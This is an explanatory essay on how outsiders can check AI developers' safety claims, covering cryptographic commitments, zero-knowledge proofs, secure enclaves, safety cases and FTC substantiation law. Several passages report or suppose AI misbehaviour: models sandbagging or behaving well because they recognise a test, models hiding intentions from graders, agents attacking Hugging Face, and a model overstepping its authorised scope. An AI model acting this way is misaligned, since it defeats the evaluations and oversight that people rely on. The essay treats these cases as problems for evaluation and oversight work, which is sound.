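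### Fixing the test in advance with a hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, often 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. A developer can therefore write a test plan, including the prompts, the number of tries, the grader and the cut-off, and publish only its hash. When the developer later shows the plan to a reviewer or the public, they can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. A match shows that the plan hasn't changed since the hash was published, as registration did for the trial with laboratory novices.

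A bare hash can give away a predictable file. If the only secret in a plan were a cut-off between 1% and 10%, in whole percentages, a reader could hash all ten versions and see which one matched. Developers avoid this by adding a long random number ρ to the message m. The published string is then a commitment,

com = Commit(m; ρ).

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) requires a cryptographic commitment, com, to be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the message m, and binding, so that the developer can't later open it as a different message.

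Hashing the prompts separately is better than hashing them as one file. The developer hashes each prompt, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes again until one string remains. With 1,000 prompts, it can then reveal any one of them and prove that it belonged to the set by supplying about ten other hashes. After the developer publishes the final string, a reviewer could pick 20 prompts at random. If a fifth of the set were harmless requests, the sample would include at least one of them about 99% of the time. This is a stronger check than the example question that STREAM asks for, because the developer doesn't choose the examples.

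Readers need to trust only whoever records the date of publication. The model's size doesn't matter, since the developer doesn't run the model, and hashing takes negligible time. *NanoZK* (2026), which describes a system for proving what a model computed, reports about 0.2 milliseconds per hash.

But a commitment doesn't show that the developer ran the test. A developer could also commit to twenty plans and reveal only the one that gave the best result, so readers need to know how many commitments it made.

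A provider should also commit to its model before the test items are drawn. Luck and colleagues showed that a provider that knows the items before fixing its model can pass with over 99% accuracy and still score below 30% on fresh items of the same kind. They found that six of nine published schemes for certifying models were at least partly vulnerable to this. A developer that writes its own prompts knows them in advance, so someone else should supply them.

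### Proving the score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For a safety test, the statement is roughly "the model whose weights have this hash gives these answers to these items". In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues describe their system as the first to produce such proofs for evaluations of arbitrary models.

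The developer rewrites the model's calculation as a long list of equations between whole numbers. Neural networks use fractions, and these equations have no ordinary division, so even rounding takes some care. To prove that b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, use the condition

2a + c = 2cb + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

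For a = 7 and c = 2, this becomes 16 = 4b + r, and only b = 4 with r = 0 satisfies it.

Software then encodes the whole list as polynomials, and the developer commits to them. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If a checker compares them at a point chosen at random from q possibilities, a false claim passes with probability at most d/q. Since q typically has more than 70 digits, that probability is effectively zero even for a list of billions of equations.

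The proof system takes the secret weights and the test items as input. It outputs the model's answers, or just the score, along with a hash of the weights and a proof that anyone can check in seconds. The items are public in the basic version that South and colleagues describe. A developer could also hide them and publish only a hash of the test. The developer could then prove that each new model beats the last on a test nobody else has seen, though South and colleagues concede that such a score means nothing in isolation.

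Readers have to trust the mathematics and the software. Some versions also depend on public starting values that a group created together, but only one member needs to have been honest. The method usually reveals the model's general architecture.

The main obstacle is computing time. The largest language model that South and colleagues tested had 250,000 parameters, thousands of times fewer than a commercial model. Proving one token took 2,781 seconds, or 46 minutes, and needed a 219 GB key file. At that rate, one machine would take almost nine years to prove 100-token replies to 1,000 prompts. Several machines could share the work, but South and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't yet handle frontier models.

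Newer systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a test of one called zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Proving one inference took 388 seconds, and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. At that rate, proving 1,000 replies would take four and a half days if one proof covered a whole reply, or more than a year if every token needed its own proof. The paper's own method cuts checking to 12 milliseconds by inspecting only one path through the network, but it reveals some of the weights to the checker.

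Claims about larger models are harder to interpret. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework "capable of supporting" DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. This describes the framework's capacity, but a buyer would also want to know how long it takes to prove one complete answer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers proofs of how a model was trained, for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but its reported times are sums of timings for single operations.

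Proofs about training could address a serious doubt about whether the developer behind the 99% claim trained its model on the test attacks. In one of their audits, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues prove that no picture in a training set resembles a copyright holder's work. The same approach could show that no training text resembles a test prompt. Their audit cost about $108 for 1,020 pictures of flowers, estimated from cloud prices, but a language model trains on vastly more material. Their most expensive audit, at $8,456, involved training a small film recommender twice. They compare this with an average of $13 million for the financial audit of a large American company, but the comparison makes the method look too cheap because the recommender was so small.

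The proof also applies to a whole-number version of the model, which may not behave exactly like the original. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues rounded down instead of to the nearest number, accuracy on a standard image test fell by up to 11 percentage points. A developer should show that the version in the proof gives the same answers as the one it sells.

### Running the test in sealed hardware

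A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. When an enclave starts, the chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hashes with a key derived from those numbers. Anyone can use the manufacturer's certificates to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip.

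*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for testing models this way. The auditor and the developer each check the enclave's signature. The auditor then uploads the encrypted test code and items, and the developer uploads the encrypted weights. The enclave runs the test and outputs a single result, signed together with hashes of the model and the test. The result goes into a public log.

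A compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B was tested on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On one benchmark, it gave toxic replies in 2.4% of cases, compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed model running on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the uncompressed model 58.9%. Compression made little difference to the toxicity rate but lowered measured ability, which would matter for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

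Schnabl and colleagues say using the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as using a GPU, but their own prices of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU imply a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches their $2.61 price for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from doing without a GPU, and they expect an enclave with a GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use.

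Trask, Messing and colleagues have since used a GPU enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026). AVERI, an auditing institute that Brundage leads, supplied prompts that no model had processed, from a private reserve held by the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. The setup hid the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators.

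Both sides also had code they wanted to hide, but hidden code could copy the other side's secrets out of the enclave. To prevent this, redacted code could use only approved operations, none of which can send data anywhere. The enclave runs nothing until both sides approve. In practice, Google's code relied on proprietary components that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI accepted the set-up without being able to inspect all of Google's code.

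Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude. That is reassuring when the cloud provider is neutral, but in this test Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the design intends. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on hardware from several manufacturers so that a reader needs to trust only one of them, but a flaw in any manufacturer's hardware could then leak the weights.

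The computing overhead was supposedly below 5%, but Trask and colleagues took that figure from Nvidia, the GPU's manufacturer, and did not measure it themselves. They found legal agreements and code review a bigger burden than computation. Model size is another limit. The tested model fit on one GPU with 80 GB of memory, but a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such GPUs working together, which Trask and colleagues have not yet tried.

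Google DeepMind (2026) called this the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. "Frontier class" is a generous label for a model more than a year old and the cheapest in its family, but the test was a big advance on a 2024 pilot that used GPT-2 and five test questions. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google its findings in confidence and no score became public. Readers therefore know the method works on a commercial model but have no new safety claim to check with it.

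*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for on-demand audits when people want to rely on cryptography alone, and enclaves when they are willing to trust the hardware. For large, continuous workloads, it recommends proving only a sample of the computations.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Whom readers must trust | Largest model shown | Cost |
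|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Test plan, items, random number | A short string, and later the plan | Whoever records the date | No limit, as the model doesn't run | About 0.2 milliseconds per hash |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Secret weights, test items | Score, hash of the weights, proof | The mathematics and software | Llama-2-7B, among those with a measured time for a full inference | 388 seconds to prove one inference |
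| Secure enclave | Encrypted weights, items and test code | Score, signed with hashes of the model and test | The chip's manufacturer, and often the cloud provider | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | About twice the price of the same kind of processor without an enclave; under 5% extra on a GPU, by Nvidia's figure |

### The 99% claim in an enclave

Suppose the developer whose model failed on 10 of 1,000 jailbreak prompts wants to prove that result. On Monday it publishes a hash of the whole system, including the weights, filters and standing instructions. On Tuesday an outside evaluator publishes a commitment to a plan with 1,000 secret prompts, one try at each, a named grader and a failure limit of 2%. On Wednesday both sides check the enclave, approve each other's code and upload their material. The enclave then signs a statement that the system matching Monday's hash, given the test matching Tuesday's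 commitment, failed on 10 of 1,000 prompts.

This would take about 15 hours and cost $6 for a model with 8 billion parameters and replies of 100 tokens, at the speed and price that Schnabl and colleagues measured. The grader would cost extra. Anyone can then confirm that the evaluator fixed the plan before the run and that this system got this score on these prompts, so the developer can't have substituted a safer model or invented a better number.

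However, the enclave doesn't correct the grader's mistakes or improve the prompts, and a test made up of 1,000 feeble attacks would get an equally valid signature. As South and colleagues put it, such an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The plan's hash also fixes the tools, token budget and number of tries, so nobody can misreport them later, but it can't ensure that the elicitation is serious. A model may also recognise the test and behave well because of it, even inside an enclave.

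If the developer held the prompts, it could secretly run several sets and publish only the best result, with a genuine signature. Logging every run in the enclave wouldn't prevent this, because the developer could test the model elsewhere and use the enclave only for a set it knew the model would pass. An evaluator can prevent this by keeping the prompts secret, so that nobody can run them without the evaluator's approval. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that could also prove that a developer ran particular tests at regular intervals during training, which would make it harder to skip an inconvenient test.

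The signature also doesn't show that customers get the tested system. Schnabl and colleagues propose that customers send their prompts to an enclave that accepts only a model with the logged hash and signs each reply. South and colleagues suggest that customers challenge answers they have already received by asking the provider to prove that the tested model could have produced them. If a provider secretly used another model for 5% of its answers, 60 random challenges would expose it about 95% of the time. At zkLLM's speed, those 60 proofs would take about six and a half hours for a model the size of Llama-2-7B.

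### Tests that the public could replay

In August 2026, Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, proposed a way for the public to repeat a developer's tests. Tang argues in *Safety cases we can check together* that outsiders can't tell whether the system described in a system card is the one they are using, or whether a test transcript is complete. Models sold under the same name on different days may differ.

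Tang proposes that each deployed version's name include a hash of the model. The developer would run the tests for its system card inside an enclave, which would record complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs. The developer would also place an identical copy of the system in escrow and commit to a release schedule, for example releasing it once public models surpass it on every risk the developer tracks. After the release, anyone could rerun the tests and compare the transcripts. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the hidden model had produced particular outputs.

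The hash in the name is the easiest part to adopt, provided it covers the filters, standing instructions and weights. Exact replay is harder because it requires the model to give the same reply to the same prompt every time. Commercial services often don't guarantee this, since small differences in the order in which processors do arithmetic can change one word and then the rest of the reply.

The escrow would eventually let everyone judge the test items as well as the score, which neither a zero-knowledge proof nor an enclave allows while the items stay secret. But someone has to decide when public models have overtaken the hidden one, and a developer that wants to protect its trade secrets has reason to delay that decision. Most customers will probably have moved on to newer models by the time of the release, so a replay would come too late to protect them from the old one. The prospect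 of a replay could still deter false claims if the developer can't postpone the release.

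## The argument from test results to a safety property

Even if a developer published its full method, had an enclave sign the score and let anyone replay the transcripts, readers would know only how one model did on one set of test items. They would still need a separate argument for expecting the deployed system to do as well with users, tasks and attackers that the test left out.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that took unwanted actions during limited internal use, including some kinds that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that a useful test should resemble real use in the mix and length of its tasks. Full documentation of the original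 tests would not have revealed the problem unless a reader had asked how well those tests matched the work the model would do.

### Where safety cases come from

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally showed that their products were safe by following detailed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules didn't encourage companies to examine the safety of a whole system. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator may now have to approve a safety case before licensing a facility.

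*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adapts the safety case to the most capable AI systems. Under its proposal, each case states its objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the conditions under which the case holds. Everyone involved starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. The developer writes the case, a separate reviewer examines it, and whoever decides on the release reads the case and the review.

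A safety case has to be about outcomes, so it isn't enough for a developer to show that it followed a good process, such as using the best available tests. If the developer argues that the model is below the thresholds in its safety policy, it also has to explain why a model below those thresholds is safe to release. Few of the reports described earlier attempt that explanation.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) summarises four types of safety argument that Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished the same year. An argument from inability is that the system couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. An argument from control is that it couldn't do so with its safeguards in place. An argument from trustworthiness is that the system will reliably behave well even though it could cause the harm. An argument from deference relies on the judgement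 of AI advisers that have proved credible.

The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Its staff helped write the template by Goemans and colleagues, and later sketched a safety case based on AI control. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

### The argument from inability

Goemans and colleagues show how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. They use a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, evidence is something like a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

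The template by Goemans and colleagues relies mainly on two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example by listing the ways an attacker might use the model and making a separate claim about each. It fails if the list is incomplete. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that can be tested. For example, "the model is bad at finding vulnerabilities" becomes "the model failed this set of vulnerability tests". Substitution fails if the tests don't represent the real activity. Goemans and colleagues include these assumptions in their diagram as side-claims that need their own support. A developer that announces only a score has made a substitution without stating the assumption that the tests represent the real activity.

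The developer begins with a risk model, which specifies an attacker, a means of harm and a target. In one example, someone without technical skills uses the model to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer concentrates on the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that can't support those is unlikely to support harder ones. This is sensible for human attackers, who mostly learn simple skills first. But AI models can be good at things people find hard and poor at things people find easy, so the developer should also show that the attacks people find harder are harder for the model too.

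Next the developer chooses proxy tasks, such as contests to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. Experts or trials with human participants can show whether success at these tasks indicates real skill. The developer then tests the model, alone or with human users, and argues that it doesn't raise an attacker to the next level of ability.

This works only for attacks that somebody has thought of. For new kinds, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the case if monitoring finds any. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches evidence directly to the claim of no novel risk, without an argument connecting them. The objection has merit, because monitoring can show that the developer would notice a new kind of attack, but not that the model is unable to produce one.

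The developer also needs to say how much risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues, in their sketch of a case, treat the risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million per year or more. By the rule of three, it would take about 30 million years of use without such an event to show from experience alone that the risk is below this limit. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative limit, "no unacceptable cyber risk", because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. That is honest, but it lets a developer decide what is acceptable after seeing the results.

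Safety engineers usually assess a risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. Feakins and colleagues point out that this is difficult when the possible harm is an existential catastrophe, because the severity seems infinite even if the probability is negligible. They think the problem is eased by a principle from British safety regulation, which requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. Under this principle, a developer might release a system once further effort to reduce a risk would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

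### Can a novice make a pathogen with this model?

A hypothetical developer claims that "this model gives novices no meaningful help in making a pathogen" because it scored 45% on a private virology test, below a cut-off of 60%. The tree below lists what else must be true. The notes in brackets show what a reader can assess from the developer's announcement and ordinary access to the product.

- The model gives novices no meaningful help in making a pathogen.
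  - 1\. The test covers the threat.
    - 1a. The developer has identified the main ways in which a novice might use the model. (Cannot be assessed)
    - 1b. A model that does badly on the test could not help much with any of them. (Cannot be assessed)
  - 2\. Elicitation was adequate.
    - 2a. The model had the tools, time and number of attempts that a determined user could give it. (Cannot be assessed)
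    - 2b. The model was trying, and neither refused questions nor held back. (Cannot be assessed)
  - 3\. The score lies below a justified threshold.
    - 3a. The score is below 60%. (Can be assessed, if the reader trusts the developer's figure)
    - 3b. A model that scores below 60% gives novices little help. (Cannot be assessed)
  - 4\. The deployed model matches the tested one.
    - 4a. The product is the version that the developer tested, or a less capable one. (Cannot be assessed)
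    - 4b. Better prompts, new tools or further training will not soon raise its ability above the threshold. (Partly: outsiders can try to improve the product's performance)

Readers can compare only 45 with 60, and that comparison ignores the error bar. Publishing the test items would let experts judge 1b and, with scores from human participants, 3b. The settings and transcripts would help with the second branch. A hash of the deployed system would settle 4a if customers could check it.

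1a depends on facts about the world, so publishing the method would not settle it. *Developing AI Risk Management* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists questions that someone would have to answer about chemical and biological weapons: which parts of the work AI could help with, for which weapons and which people, how much it could help, and how anyone would know which models were capable of it. A virology test covers some of the knowledge involved, but a novice may need more help with obtaining materials or working out why an experiment failed.

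The developer's argument holds only if all four branches hold. A reader who thinks each branch is 90% likely to hold should put the chance that they all hold at 66% if they are independent, and between 60% and 90% if they aren't. If the reader can't assess the elicitation and gives that branch a 50% chance, the whole argument has at most a 50% chance of holding, however strong the other three branches are. The model could still be harmless even if the argument fails.

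A trial with novices would provide more direct evidence, but the developer would still have to define "meaningful". If doubling the success rate counts as meaningful help, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't rule out such help. A developer that used this trial would also have to argue that its own model was no more helpful than the ones Hong and colleagues tested in 2025.

The argument also holds only for a limited time. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and tools, and for a certain amount of extra training. If the model exceeds either allowance, the developer has to prepare a new case. A score announced without a method has no such limits, so readers can't tell when it is out of date.

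### Defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason why an argument might fail. Goemans and colleagues put defeaters in the diagram next to the claims they could undermine, so readers can see where the case might be wrong and what the developer would have to do to fix it.

A reviewer can check each claim by asking how it could be false even if all the evidence is accurate. In the pathogen case, the model might have recognised the test and deliberately answered badly, which would undermine claim 2b. A novice might combine the model with specialised biology software that the developer never tried, which would undermine claim 2a.

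The developer can answer a defeater with new evidence. For instance, it could check whether the model was holding back by training a copy to do its best on similar questions and then retesting it. If the score rose only from 45% to 47%, the defeater would be much less worrying, though the training might not have worked. A rise to 65% would show that the original score was misleading and that the model is above the cut-off.

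When the evidence isn't available, the developer can narrow the claim, perhaps to novices who use the model without other biology software, or leave the defeater unanswered and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues describe how older industries handle the second option. The developer records everything it did to reduce the risk, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept what remains or spend more on reducing it. If something later goes wrong, it is clear who accepted the risk and why.

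When a developer doesn't disclose its method, outsiders can still list defeaters, but only the developer can answer them. Listing them is still useful because it turns a general complaint about secrecy into specific requests. For example, a developer can easily say whether the model refused any questions, and the answer reveals nothing dangerous. If the developer declines to answer, readers have good reason to lower their estimate for that branch of the argument.

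Developers should list their own defeaters too, since they know where the tests were weak. But they have a motive to list only the ones they can answer. Reviewers can guard against this by writing their own list before they read the developer's.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod Review

A team that sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A recent safety case was supposed to identify such dangers, but the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in the *Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry, that it had missed the most important ones. The people responsible had assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service was safe anyway, and the safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

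An AI developer can easily make the same assumption about a model whose predecessors caused no obvious harm. Feakins and colleagues report an objection by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort how people reason. He would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Buhl and colleagues cite other critics who think adequate safety cases are so hard to write and review that relying on safety cases gives false assurance.

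Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that few empirical studies show whether safety cases work, partly because serious accidents are rare. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but they are less impartial judges because they write and review safety cases for a living.

Feakins and colleagues reply that the problem is writing the safety case too late. They call the result "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision somebody has already made. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers reduced the dangers throughout its design, and tests such as bird strikes are only one part of the argument. A team that starts the safety case alongside the design can still reduce the hazards it finds. They argue that AI teams mostly start the safety case after development, then conclude that a model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it.

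A safety case for dangerous knowledge about biology would start with the training data. The developer would record why it couldn't remove all the relevant material, how far training the model to refuse reduces the danger, what further safeguards the model needs, and what risk remains. Each step would have its own evidence, and the developer would keep updating the case until it withdrew the model. The developer would have to disclose much more than a final test score, at least to reviewers.

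The Nimrod aircraft's safety case came decades after its design, which gives some support to the reply that safety cases should start early. But starting early doesn't remove a company's wish to release its product, and a team that has spent two years on a safety case may be even less willing to abandon it, so outside reviewers are still necessary.

Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were designed to replace safety cases and that the UK's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the idea would fail for AI. Having a second team argue that the model is dangerous seems to address confirmation bias directly, provided both teams see the same evidence.

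### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Most AI safety cases concern the decision to release a model, but a model can cause harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI was delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence of alignment. The article did not say how much evidence would be enough.

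On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more general rule, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that such cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

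The proposal includes initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation, many of which are described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under these guidelines, developers should check that training tasks don't reward cheating, and should keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions. They should limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before the run has to stop. They should also have strong models attack their own sandboxes, store transcripts where nobody can alter them, and use monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

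These details are useful and other developers could adopt them, but they mostly describe good process, and a safety case needs an argument that the process achieves an acceptable outcome. A reviewer judging a particular run would need to know how often the monitoring misses misbehaviour, what the limits are and why they are low enough. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer that followed them would still need a separate argument for deploying the model inside or outside the company.

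In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure the proposal would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI has done so. In November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases as one of its new processes. Readers would learn much more from a completed case, even a redacted one, because they could see which branches of the argument the company had supported and which it had left open.

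OpenAI showed that bad results could stop a release when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within its authorised scope. This is a good sign, since a safety argument that no result could overturn would be worthless, but it doesn't show whether a written safety case played any part in the decision.

According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI extended the idea to the whole industry on November 30, proposing that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

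InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are difficult to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published the values for its own models, but they came from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. If a threshold depends on such a number, nobody outside the company can tell when a model has crossed it and a safety case is due.

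### Imperfect cases now or full rigour first

Karnofsky argues that companies should adopt risk practices before they can fully justify them. He thinks reaching the standards of older industries could take decades, while AI products appear every few months. He compares early safety policies to the first version of a product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds faults. Google DeepMind called its 2024 safety framework "exploratory" and said it expected the framework to change significantly.

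The comparison with older industries supports him up to a point. A risk assessment for an American nuclear plant covers a limited set of events that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. A drug trial measures effects that the researchers specified in advance. An AI model has a much wider range of uses, and engineers can't derive its behaviour from its design. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that developers have to gather evidence about behaviour by experiment because the systems are so opaque.

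Karnofsky disagrees both with people who want to delay AI development until risk management is mature and with people who want to delay regulation until then. He finds both positions less appealing and less realistic given how long the wait might be. He thinks critics should spend less time on the lack of rigour in early policies and more on how often companies revise them, and on whether companies list the open questions and eventually resolve them.

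Feakins and colleagues set a stricter standard, writing that in any other safety-critical industry it would not be enough to test a finished system, ignore the earlier decisions that shaped it, and then claim that it was safe to deploy. The newness of AI doesn't excuse a developer, because the developer chose to release the product. Brundage and colleagues likewise observe that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts.

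One of Karnofsky's premises has weakened since 2024. He wrote that there were no AI systems to study that clearly posed the weapons risk, but four leading developers have since conceded that their own models might have dangerous biological abilities. Researchers can now experiment on such models, so developers have less excuse for leaving a threshold unexplained. An early policy that turns out to be wrong could also do more damage now.

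The two positions conflict more over what developers may conclude than over what they should publish. Karnofsky's approach depends on people noticing and correcting mistakes, which is much harder if the method is secret, so his argument doesn't support withholding it. A developer could publish an incomplete case for the pathogen claim, listing the unanswered defeaters and giving a date for the next revision. It could report that the model scored 45% and that nobody had yet tested it with laboratory software. But by the standard of Feakins and colleagues, it could not conclude that the model gives novices no meaningful help.

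## What law requires in support of a safety claim

In the United States, a company that advertises a fact about its product must have a reasonable basis for the claim before making it. Without one, the claim is unlawful even if it turns out to be true. This rule is the substantiation doctrine of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices false advertising. Some newer laws and settlements require a company to explain how it calculated a figure or publish its safety practices, while others require it to show its methods to a regulator or hire an auditor.

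### Evidence before the claim

Under an FTC policy statement from the 1980s, how much evidence a company needs depends partly on what its advertisement says. If the advertisement says "tests prove" something, the FTC expects the company to have at least that level of support. If the advertisement mentions no support, the FTC assumes consumers expect the company to have a reasonable basis for the claim. Since a 1972 case against Pfizer, the FTC has decided what is reasonable by considering the product, the type of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence, and what experts in the field would accept.

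Under these factors, an AI company would need more evidence for a claim about nerve agents than for one about rude jokes. The factors would also allow for the cost of testing, which is high for rare failures. The most uncertain factor is what experts would accept. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that standards of evidence for AI performance are still developing, but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model. Published reporting standards such as STREAM could help the FTC show what experts expect.

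The doctrine is weakest against vague claims. American advertising law allows puffery, boasts so general that no sensible buyer would rely on them. A developer probably needs no evidence to say "We take safety seriously" but does need it to say "99% of attempts failed." A cautious lawyer might so advise the developer to replace the figure with the boast, which would tell readers less.

The doctrine also doesn't require the company to publish its evidence. The company keeps the evidence on file, and the FTC can demand to see it. A reader of an advertised figure can't assess the test, but has some reason to think the company ran one.

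### Workado's 98%

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI model had written a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and, from September 2023, charged $49 a month for unlimited use. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built the model behind the tool or tested the tool on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online with their test results.

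The students had trained the model on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% was a real result, but it came from tests on academic writing, whereas Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday text. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the texts that AI had written.

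An FTC press release confused the two lower figures, which measure different things, by giving 53% as the accuracy on general text. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have classified 95.8% of the human texts correctly (2 × 74.5 − 53.2). It would have missed nearly half of the AI texts but wrongly flagged about 4% of the human texts. A student accused of cheating would care much more about how often the model wrongly flags human texts than how often it misses AI texts, and that rate can't be determined from either the 98% or the 53% figure.

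The evidence against Workado's claim was already public, but a careful customer could have found it only by knowing which model the tool used. Workado did not name the model in its advertisements and instead said that the tool had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, final since August 2025, bars the company from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". This means tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be sufficient in quantity and recent enough to support the claim.

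The order also lists the records that Workado has to keep:

- the test protocols, any changes to them, and the reasons for the methods and measures
- the test data and where they came from
- how the company processed the test data, and how this compares with the training data
- the steps it took to avoid overlap between training and test data
- why the test data suit the way people will use the product
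- all statistical analysis, including preliminary work

Workado must also keep any evidence that contradicts a claim until five years after it last makes that claim. This addresses the selective reporting described earlier, because a company that ran five tests and advertised the best would have to keep the other four results, which an FTC investigator could then see even though readers of the advertisement could not.

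Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to add independent testing to the Workado order. The latter group also wanted Workado to state its tools' effectiveness on its website. The FTC declined, replying that the duty to have and keep evidence was adequate.

The FTC seems to have considered requiring more disclosure at some point. Its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) states that Workado must post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. Neither the final order nor the April version of the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) includes this duty. Both still refer to a provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence", which neither contains. Most likely, someone deleted the provision and missed the cross-references. With it, the order would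 have come much closer to requiring Workado to publish its method.

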